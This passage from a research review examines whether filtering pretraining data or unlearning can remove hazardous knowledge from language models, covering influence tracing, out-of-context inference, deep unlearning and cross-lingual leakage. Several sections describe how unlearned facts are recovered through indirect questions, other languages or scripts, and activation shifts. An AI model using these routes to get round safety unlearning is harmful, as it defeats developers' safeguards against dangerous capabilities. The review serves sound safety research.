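The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. For reasoning, the researchers gave credit even when the steps of an answer were scattered across several documents. A keyword search found reasoning steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so the low figures aren't due only to answers missing from the sample.

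The documents that ranked highly often contained what Ruis and colleagues call procedural knowledge, meaning text that shows how to reach a solution through a formula, code or a similar worked problem. For example, a document that uses the formula $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$ to find that the slope between (1, 2) and (3, 8) is 3 shows how to find the slope between other pairs of points without giving their answers. Documents giving the slope method in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. The same few documents recurred across questions, with 18 different documents on the smaller model and 8 on the larger.

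To measure overlap across the whole sample, the researchers correlated all 5 million scores for every pair of questions. Many pairs that used the same procedure with different numbers had a clear positive correlation, while most pairs of factual questions had none. The layout of the worked steps seemed to explain some of the correlation. But layout probably isn't the main cause, because control questions that looked alike and needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation.

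Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. This is the main evidence that reasoning is diffuse, but the share curves don't support that conclusion. On the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, the opposite of what the invented example would lead us to expect. Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated reasoning question was unrelated to the question. They also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents.

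The researchers scored only a sample of the corpus, so both models might rely on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely for simple arithmetic, and that seems right. It's less obvious for a specialised technique that only a handful of manuals describe. That capability would be procedural but still rest on few documents, and experiments on school mathematics can't show how common such cases are.

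Cohere's training data is private, but work on open corpora points in a similar direction. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) counted how often related phrases from a test question and its answer appear together in the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models. They then checked whether the models gave higher probabilities to answers when these phrases appeared together more often. The rank correlation exceeded 0.35 for trivia questions, was weaker for academic exam questions, and was not statistically significant for translation or school mathematics problems. The mathematics result is weak evidence because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of those problems, so there was little skill to trace.

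*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a stronger family of open models. The 32-billion-weight version solved 90.1 per cent of a set of mathematics problems that were in its training data and 87.6 per cent of comparable problems that weren't. Removing those problems from the training data would probably have made little difference to the model's skill at such problems.

### Influential documents that don't state the fact

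Forget sets should be easier to build for facts, because a developer can search for the documents that state them. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the paper that introduced TrackStar, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether those documents are the ones that influence the model's output. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages of web text and scored every passage against 5,415 facts.

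TrackStar's top ten passages included at least one that stated or implied the fact for 51.5 per cent of the facts, compared with 84.5 per cent for keyword search. But when the researchers gave the finished model one extra training step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and the keyword passages by 0.83. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than those TrackStar retrieved.

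The other passages supplied several kinds of help:

- Some strengthened a general expectation, for example that the answer to a question about a language is often "English".
- Some shared only a name. For a question about where an Ethiopian man called Alemayehu Shumye died, a top passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have been guessing from the name.
- Some gave a clue one step away. A passage saying that a poet was born in Amsterdam helped with a question about his native language.
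- A few were irrelevant, often because they were long or repetitive.

Taking one extra training step on a passage measures what it adds to a model that has already been trained. A passage stating a fact the model knows well may add very little, even if the model would never have learned the fact without passages like it. Chang and colleagues also found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models got larger and trained for longer, which is encouraging for anyone trying to list the documents responsible for a capability.

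Retraining gives a more direct test. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on open corpora with and without the sentences supporting a set of facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, of the ten most influential sentences for a fact, only 19 per cent mentioned both of its entities (Paris and France, say), while 66 per cent mentioned just one. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent when the researchers removed every sentence containing both entities, as well as sentences containing just one if that entity was reasonably uncommon.

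The small drop in accuracy understates how much the model's answers changed. The original accuracy of 20.5 per cent is about 660 facts. The retrained model lost 261 of these but gained others, partly because the filter had also removed names that served as wrong answers. It kept about 400 of the 660 despite a careful search for the sentences that stated them. The filter may have missed some nicknames or unusual spellings, and the model may have guessed some answers from a list of options.

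In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) measured what a broader search would require. They picked facts that OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights had each just learned, then repeated that short stretch of training with some documents swapped out.

| Documents replaced | Share of the stretch | Effect on the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Those mentioning both entities | 0.5 to 4.7% | Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above a simple guessing rule |
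| Those mentioning either entity | 17.3 to 43.7% | Learning stopped completely |

Documents from earlier in training could still have contributed, so the first row probably overstates how much would survive a thorough removal. The second row covers a set of facts, many about well-known places and companies, and a single obscure fact would require removing far fewer documents. But that is still a lot to remove for simple facts, and removing only the narrower list, which most people would have thought complete, wasn't enough.

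### How often does a fact have to appear?

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) showed that models answer a factual question more reliably when more pretraining documents mention the entities in the question and its answer. It included a retraining experiment that removed about 30 per cent of the corpus, according to Nadkarni and colleagues.

Later work suggests roughly how many times a model must see a fact to learn it. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose mostly between about 10 and 100 exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted invented facts in the training data of models with 360 million weights. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

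A threshold like this would help a developer, because a forget set could miss a few documents and still work, as with the planted backdoors. But the threshold seems to depend heavily on the model and the test. Ye and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about entities that appear exactly once in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, and compared them with questions about very common entities. Random guessing would get 25 per cent of the answers right.

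| Model | Common entities | Entities seen once |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% |

Some of the margin over guessing must come from clues in the questions. Matching names exactly would also miss paraphrases elsewhere in the corpus, and picking an answer from four options is easier than producing it. Still, the larger model did much better on the rare entities, so a document that hardly matters to one model could matter to a larger one.

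Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the data. The formula explained 60 per cent of the variation across 16 models. In straight-line approximations, a tenfold increase in the number of weights raised quality by about 0.22 in three of the four model families, and a tenfold increase in the number of scholarly works raised it by about 0.08 across families.

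The formula adds size and frequency together, so a larger model can make up for scarcer text. This fits O'Brien's expectation that filtering will eventually fail as models improve. The formula is only a rough guide, because $S$ counts published works rather than training documents, and new works add new facts as well as repeating old ones. *LMEnt* (2025) also found that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns or forgets, and suggests that when a fact first appears in training may matter too.

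### A skill that needs both

Repairing a discontinued gear hub takes both rare and common knowledge. The mechanic needs an unusual adjustment figure that only a few old manuals give, and also has to isolate a fault, read a diagram and plan the order of the work. A hazardous skill similarly combines some rare technical facts with laboratory practice, programming or planning that people use every day for harmless purposes.

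A document list can plausibly cover the rare facts, especially those with distinctive terms, and might also cover a rare technique that few documents describe. But even these documents aren't easy to find automatically. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) used software to find and mask every name in a pretraining corpus, but the software missed 10 to 13 per cent of the mentions and was more likely to miss rare names.

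A forget set that covers only the rare part of a skill could still greatly reduce how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model knows the adjustment figure with probability 0.9 and can handle the general work with probability 0.8. If the two are independent, it succeeds 72 per cent of the time. If deleting the old manuals cuts the first probability to 0.05, success falls to 4 per cent, even though every document about fault-finding is still in the corpus.

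However, this works only while the figure is missing. If a user puts it in the prompt, success returns to 80 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models similarly did well when given the relevant abstract. A model with good general skills might also infer the figure from other evidence.

Deleting the general part as well would close that gap, but a forget set built from rankings like those for Ruis and colleagues' reasoning questions would also remove a lot of ordinary programming and mathematics. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites used heavily by programmers, supplied ten times more of the top-ranked documents for those questions than its share of the corpus would predict, and other sources of code supplied about twice their share.

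Hazards probably differ in how much they depend on rare facts and how much on general skills. Where the main obstacle is specialised knowledge, as in some areas of biology, deleting the rare facts could remove much of the danger. But much of what a cyber attacker needs is ordinary programming and debugging, and deleting the documents that teach those skills would leave a developer with a model that can't write software.

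## Can a model learn what no document states?

Suppose one document in a corpus states that a village bicycle factory opened in 1922, and a report of a village fair mentions that the factory celebrated its tenth anniversary in 1932. If a developer deletes the first document, no remaining document states the opening year. A model trained on the rest could still infer the year from the fair report, but a search for documents that state it would miss that report.

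A model can learn what no document states through out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from evidence that was in its training data but not in the prompt. Evans (2026) explains in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* that this reasoning can be deductive or inductive. Deduction combines separate facts. For example, a model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" when asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born has probably combined her birth year with the year of his prize. Induction infers something hidden from many observations, none of which reveals it alone.

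### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested induction because they worried about this gap in data filtering. They gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of each coded city's distance and direction from known cities, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney.

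The hidden city's distance from Sydney only places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another known city, narrows it down to at most two points, and a third usually leaves only one. The researchers made the problem harder by adding noise to the distances and leaving out every known city within 2,000 km of the hidden one.

The researchers trained ten models, each on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 for each hidden city. They then asked the models which city a code name stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. On average, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time. When asked to pick a common local food from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57 per cent.

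No training document identifies City 50337 as Paris, so a search for one would find nothing. Leave-one-out retraining would probably find nothing either, since the other 5,044 examples would still be enough for the model to infer the city.

The other four tasks had the same form, with results that ranged from good to poor.

| Task | Training examples | What GPT-3.5 had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
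| Coins | Single flips of named coins | Whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities distinguished the two coins in 22 of 24 cases |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of functions with code names | The definition, such as $x + 14$ | Right for most simple functions, worse for more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions produced them | Poor, but better than chance |
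| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80 per cent probability on the right value |

Evidence can be spread thinly across many observations. In the coin task, each flip was a separate observation, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence.

Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable. Results varied a lot and depended on how they worded the prompts. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to reason this way about anything dangerous, because that would take much more complex inferences. They had also trained the models on special datasets that contained little but the relevant evidence, which in a pretraining corpus would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents.

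GPT-3.5 is now long out of date, and GPT-4 did better on all four tasks the researchers gave it, so 56 per cent is better read as an early measurement than as a limit. In later experiments, models have inferred broader things. Evans describes a model that learned to choose risky financial options from examples that never mentioned risk, and then described itself as "risk-loving". *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act as if it were from the nineteenth century in general.

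Evidence that models can infer specific facts, as opposed to dispositions, is still patchy. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of their replies. After seeing sample replies in German, the model could identify itself as Pangolin, the chatbot that always answers in German, but it struggled to name the other two from their replies. Inferences can also be false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found in five language models that the same tendency to associate concepts leads to correct conclusions when the concepts are causally related and to invented ones when they aren't. A model that infers deleted information may therefore get it wrong.

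### A fact and everything that implies it

The factory example suggests a stricter standard for deletion, under which a fact is gone only if nobody could deduce it from what the model still knows. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this deep unlearning. Let $K$ be the set of facts a model knows and $R$ a set of rules for deriving one fact from others. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains everything in $K$, plus everything that follows from it by applying the rules as many times as you like. If an unlearning method removes the facts in $U$, it has deeply unlearned a target fact $k$ when

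$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

Take their example of an invented family, with one fact added. The model knows that

- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross (the target),
- Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross,
- Camila's husband is Xavier,
- Xavier's wife is Camila.

One rule is that if a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child. This rule ignores second marriages. Another is that if Xavier's wife is Camila, then Camila's husband is Xavier.

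| Facts deleted | Facts left | Can anyone deduce the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Father, husband, wife | Yes, from the father and husband facts |
| Child, husband | Father, wife | Yes, because the wife fact restores the husband fact |
| Child, father | Husband, wife | No |

Only the last deletion is deep. Removing the child, husband and wife facts would also have worked, so there can be more than one way to prevent a fact from being inferred.

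Wu and colleagues built a benchmark from 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing relationships. They taught these facts to four models with between 1.3 and 8 billion weights, then used four unlearning methods to try to make each model forget 55 target facts, one at a time. A minimal removal set contains just enough facts that, once they are removed, the target can't be deduced from the rest. Recall is the share of this set that the method removed. If there are several minimal sets, recall is calculated on the one the method came closest to removing. Accuracy is the share of the remaining facts that the model kept.

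No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best result came from gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to raise the loss on the target. When it reached a recall of 0.8 on Llama2-7b, accuracy was 0.77, so in forgetting a single fact the model also lost nearly a quarter of the facts it should have kept. Gradient ascent easily removed the target fact alone. Removing the supporting facts as well was difficult, since deeply unlearning one relationship can require removing more than ten facts.

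A forget set lists documents, and each of those ten or more facts may appear in many of them. Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining experiment showed how hard it is to remove even one fact by deleting the sentences that state it. The 48 rules are also unusually tidy. Nobody has a complete list of the rules by which one fact about engineering or biology follows from others, and without that list, a developer can't compute the closure.

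### Searching for the supporting facts

Ordinary unlearning methods often suppress a fact when someone asks for it directly but not when someone asks indirectly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared direct questions with six logical forms of indirect question. One method cut a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy by 80 per cent on direct questions but left it almost unchanged on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence to a false premise. Results for the other methods and models also varied widely with the form of the question, so a developer who tested only direct questions could badly overestimate how much a model had forgotten.

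*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) describes DUMIC, a method that tries to find and remove the supporting facts along with the fact to be forgotten. For example, to make a model forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, a developer also has to deal with the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

DUMIC starts at one end of the target fact (Ron) and asks the model about related people and things. It also decodes names from the model's internal activations, since these can include connections that its answers leave out. It repeats this for each new name until it has chains of facts leading to the other end (Ginny). A second language model then checks whether each chain implies the target. Finally, DUMIC looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain it has found. A fact has a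 higher weight if the model is more confident of it.

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books in each of two models. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact found, and the targets plus only the facts in the cut. These are the results with gradient ascent, where a broken-chains score of 0 means the supporting chains were as strong as before and 1 means every chain was broken.

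| Model | Forget set | Chains broken | Answers on nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all support | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
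| Gemma4-31B | Targets and cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Deleting everything that supported the targets severely damaged Gemma4-31B. The cut avoided this damage and still broke more chains than deleting the targets alone. But the score measures the model's confidence in the supporting facts, not whether it can still work out the target. A cut also can only break chains that the search has found. The search found at least one valid chain for 96 per cent of targets on Qwen and 93 per cent on Gemma. When the researchers instead searched a map of relationships built from the books, they found chains for every target, and about twice as many chains on Gemma (2,794 against 1,376).

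DUMIC also performed worse as the list of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that the search missed more of the chains for the added targets. Harry Potter also involves a limited set of facts, with a fixed text to check the search against. A hazardous skill would involve far more facts, and many of the chains would include ordinary science that the developer wants to keep.

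### How well do models combine what they remember?

Deep unlearning assumes that a fact is unsafe if it can be deduced, but a model may not be able to deduce it. There's good evidence that models are bad at combining remembered facts when they have to answer without writing out their reasoning.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models this way in *ImplicitHop*. Some of their questions chain facts from Wikidata, a public database. "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" takes two steps, finding the director and then the director's birth year. The researchers removed chains with obvious shortcuts and used a chain only if the model could answer every step as a separate question. The three models they describe in detail correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of questions with two steps and at most 12 per cent of those with four or more.

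The same models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. The researchers replaced the real names with invented ones, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains. All three models answered every two-step question correctly and at least 94 per cent of three-step ones. At six steps, accuracy fell to between 4 and 29 per cent.

Closed models show a similar pattern and have clearly improved over time. In January 2026, Greenblatt reported results in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died.

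| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question. These numbers were unrelated to the answer, but adding them raised Gemini's two-step score from 46 to 60 per cent, perhaps by letting the model do more computation before answering. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its written reasoning, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

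In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where the ability comes from. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a closest friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts, such as when Thierry was born or who Zinedine's closest friend is, but only about 1 per cent of two-step questions, such as when Zinedine's closest friend was born.

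The researchers then added two-step statements about only some of the people to the pretraining data. They fine-tuned the models on two-step questions about most of that group and tested them on the rest, and accuracy rose to as much as 76 per cent. For people who had never appeared in a two-step statement, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in every version of the experiment. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations for particular people, not a general way of combining facts.

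That would be reassuring for a developer, who could delete only the documents that combine the facts and keep those that state them separately. But these models had at most 774 million weights, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test whether related facts have the same effect when they merely appear near each other in ordinary long documents. Gemini 3 Pro is unlikely to have seen most of Greenblatt's odd combinations in training, so large models probably don't need to see each particular combination. They may instead need the facts to be well known. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could succeed when one of the facts was real.

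### Inferring in training, reasoning in writing

GPT-3.5 could locate Paris from thousands of distances, while much newer models stumble over a chain of four known facts, probably because GPT-3.5 made the inference during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to infer the cities. They think each new distance seen in fine-tuning adjusted the weights towards an answer that fitted all the others, so the model had already learned what City 50337 stood for before anyone asked about it. Training doesn't combine a chain of separate facts in this way, so the model has to find each one in turn while it produces the answer.

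The question about food fits this account. To answer it, the model had to combine a newly inferred fact, the city, with common knowledge about what people eat there. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could handle a similar mixture of invented and real facts. A model might combine a hazardous fact inferred from scattered hints with textbook science in the same way.

Models struggle to chain remembered facts only when they have to answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing can recall the director of Jaws, write down the name, and then recall when that person was born. Each written step becomes part of the context, so the next step needs only one recall. Detkov and colleagues found that models combine facts far more reliably when the facts are in the context. If each recall independently succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a four-step chain succeeds $0.95^4$, or about 81 per cent, of the time. Without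 written reasoning, the models in *ImplicitHop* succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time.

So what a forget set must contain depends partly on how well the model reasons. If the model can only answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning, deleting the documents that state a fact might be enough, even if the facts that imply it remain. If the model reasons well in writing, the forget set would also have to include enough of the documents behind those other facts that the model couldn't infer the deleted one. Removing the model's ability to reason isn't a realistic alternative, since that ability seems to draw on a very broad range of ordinary documents.

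The cloze test that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models scores answers directly from the model's probabilities, so it can't detect anything a model would need to work out in several written steps. That probably made little difference for their fairly weak models, but a strong reasoning model could score at chance on the same test and still be able to reconstruct the knowledge in a minute of writing.

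Some facts are much easier to keep a model from inferring than others. If a manufacturer chose a gear hub's adjustment figure more or less arbitrarily, a model can't deduce it from general principles, so deleting the manuals and the few documents that hint at the figure would remove it permanently. A gear ratio, however, follows from the number of teeth on each wheel, so any model that can count teeth and divide would still get it right even if a developer deleted every document that gives the ratio.

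## What does an English-text forget set miss?

Suppose the maker of that discontinued gear hub also published a German manual, a spreadsheet of settings and a wall chart for workshops. All three give the adjustment figure, but a search for English sentences about gear hubs would find none of them. If a developer deleted every English manual, a model could still learn the figure from these three documents.

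### French inside English pages

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an early example of a model learning something that seemed to be missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford recount that its training documents were in English, but that some contained short passages of French. In their example, a writer says he isn't the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he's not an imbecile. Researchers found that suitable prompts could get basic French out of the trained model.

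A filter that classifies whole documents would label a mostly English page as English and keep it, even if it contained a fragment about the hazardous subject in another language. Rathi and Radford's token filtering could catch the fragment, but only if its classifier recognises the subject in that language. A classifier trained on English medical text might well miss a Spanish sentence about dosage.

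### Influence from one language to another

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues tested whether English documents influence answers in other languages. For each of two English queries, they found the ten most influential English training passages. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same passages again. In a model with 810 million weights, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew steadily with model size, up to 52 billion weights.

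The researchers tested only two queries and measured only how English text influences other languages. But the influence formula is symmetric in the query and document gradients, so if English text helps with a Korean question, similar Korean text should help with an English one. Documents in other languages therefore probably matter more to a forget set as models get larger.

In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) fine-tuned XLM-R, an older multilingual model, on 2,000 examples in each of five languages, for tasks that included judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. For each test item, they found the 100 most influential fine-tuning examples by comparing gradients at several points in training. Examples in the test item's own language had the most influence, but those in other languages also had a large influence, except when the test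 item was in Korean, which the model handled more or less separately.

Even when the researchers doubled the data in one language, more than half of the most influential examples for that language came from other languages, again except for Korean. The other four languages still made up two thirds of the data, which makes this result less striking.

A more worrying result came when the researchers retrained the model without Korean examples and then without Spanish ones. Accuracy was 74 per cent without Korean and 81 per cent without Spanish, compared with 83 per cent for the original model. The examples that most influenced the model without Korean were mostly ones that had little influence on the original. Only 5 per cent were translations of the Korean examples that had influenced the original, and few of the original's influential examples in other languages stayed near the top of the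 ranking. A ranking made before a deletion may therefore miss the documents that become influential afterwards. Some of the change could be noise, though, since Lee and colleagues found that rankings can differ almost completely between training runs.

### Unlearning in one language, testing in another

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, built a case in which an English search would find nothing. They wrote false details into 100 news stories and trained nine versions of Llama3-8B, each on the true stories in English and the false details in only one language, such as English, German, Urdu or Hausa. The false details also appeared in answers to questions in other languages, including English, but spread less from languages that differ more from English. False details in Hausa appeared in 82 of 100 answers to Hausa questions, but in at most 11 answers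 in any other language.

The researchers then tried to make the model unlearn the false details with new fake articles. The table shows the change in false answers when the original fakes weren't in English. High-resource languages, such as French, have plenty of text online, and low-resource languages have much less.

| Language used for unlearning | English questions | Questions in the fakes' language | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
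|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller falls, some rises |
| The fakes' language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Half of each | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

A developer who unlearned and tested only in English would think the unlearning was almost complete. Unlearning in both English and the source's language worked very well, but it requires knowing what that language is. Unlearning in 20 unrelated languages instead raised false answers by 30 per cent in English and 117 per cent in low-resource languages.

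Forgetting spreads even less when the training data contains the same facts in several languages. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse 8B facts about invented authors in ten languages, then made it forget some of them in one language at a time. The forgetting stayed mostly in that language but spread somewhat between related languages, and similarity of grammar predicted the spread best.

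*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering 174 combinations of language and script. The researchers fine-tuned three families of models on invented facts in one language, made them unlearn some of those facts in that language, and tested them in the others. Removal of 100 per cent means that the right answer is no more probable than in a model that never saw the facts.

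| Unlearning method | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 71% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 30% | 49% |
| RMU | 18% | 75% |

Li and colleagues published the RMU method with WMDP. GradDiff did best partly because it overshot, reducing correct answers below the level of the model that had never seen the facts.

A model can still recall an unlearned fact when the question is written in a different alphabet. In one example, Skow and colleagues used Hindi questions spelled in Roman letters for unlearning. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 for a question in that spelling, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the same question in ordinary Hindi script.

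Unlearning in every language at once did more damage to the models' knowledge of other facts and to their general command of languages. The researchers therefore looked for the best three of the six languages to use. The results depended heavily on which three they chose, but even the best sets left between 20 and 46 per cent of the original access in the other three languages.

### Is there a shared layer to edit?

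These results look bad for a developer, but editing the model's middle layers may help. Researchers think that the early layers of a multilingual model handle the surface features of each language, the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share, and the late layers turn that meaning back into a particular language. If so, an edit to the middle layers should work in every language.

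Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, found good support for this idea. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B forget high-school chemistry using text in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Editing a late layer left the English chemistry score at 86 per cent. Editing an early layer cut it to 2 per cent, but also cut the German score on history and law from 58 to 1 per cent. Editing only a carefully chosen middle layer removed the target knowledge almost completely while preserving general abilities, in up to 12 languages and three model families. When they decoded the model's intermediate layers, the knowledge seemed to be missing there too.

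*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) is also fairly encouraging. Most of the methods Lizzo and Heck tested failed outside the language used for unlearning, but their own method, which finds and removes the directions in the weights that encode the target facts, worked across languages. Forgetting also spread better across languages in newer models, for example in Llama 4 than in Llama 3.

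Unlearning in one language can lower a model's scores in another without deleting the knowledge. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, studied Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B in five languages. In a model that had learned its facts in Turkish, unlearning in English cut the Turkish score by 55 points out of 99, but the early and middle layers hardly changed. The researchers then unlearned a different set of facts, measured how this shifted the model's activations, and subtracted that shift from the first model's activations while it was running. This recovered about half of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma.

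The two findings are compatible because Xiang and colleagues used ordinary methods that don't target the middle layers. It would be useful to know whether their recovery technique also works on a model that Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu have edited.

### Programs, tables and sequences

A model can learn a method from a program that doesn't describe it in words. For example, a function that receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns *a* divided by *b* contains the whole method for working out a gear ratio, even if the file has no comments and the word "gear" never appears in it.

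A table can also teach a capability without describing it in prose. Suppose a file contains thousands of rows like 48, 16, 3.0 and 44, 11, 4.0 and 36, 18, 2.0. The first two numbers are the teeth on a bicycle's front and rear sprockets, and the third is the gear ratio. Training rewards a model for predicting the last number in each row, and the only reliable way to do that is to divide the first number by the second. GPT-3.5 inferred simple functions from individual input-output pairs in much this way. A classifier that looks for prose about bicycles would miss this file because it contains only numbers.

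Scientific data is often not English text, as with the protein sequences that Maiwald and colleagues filtered. If someone had copied those sequences from the labelled database into an unlabelled file on a code-hosting site, a developer would have to search for the actual strings of letters to find them.

Even careful attribution studies can leave this material out. Matlin and colleagues sorted OLMo3-7B's training data with a classifier made for web pages, whose categories don't suit source code or an encyclopedia. The collections of code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles, about 165 million distinct documents or 13 per cent, therefore went uncategorised. Since the researchers sampled only from the categorised documents, none of these received an influence score.

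A forget set based on a map of web pages would leave all the code in the training data. That omission matters little for a map of social reasoning but a lot for technical skills, because code was prominent in Ruis and colleagues' rankings for mathematical questions.

Influence scores can find such material if the search includes it. Grosse and colleagues gave their models part of a Python program for binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, with all the informative names replaced by single letters. One of the most influential passages for the largest model was a binary search written in Java, while the top passage for the smallest model just repeated the letters A, B and C. This is another reason not to run the attribution on a small model to save compute.

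### Diagrams and recordings

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projection layer converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the text.

Suppose a training example pairs a photograph of the gear hub with the caption "Set to 4.2 mm". By learning to predict the caption from the picture, the model connects that hub with that measurement. A text filter would have only four harmless words to check. In a repair video, the mechanic might say "turn this until the marks line up" while the picture shows what "this" is. The words and pictures together teach the procedure, but the transcript alone could be useless to a search, and probably to a reader.

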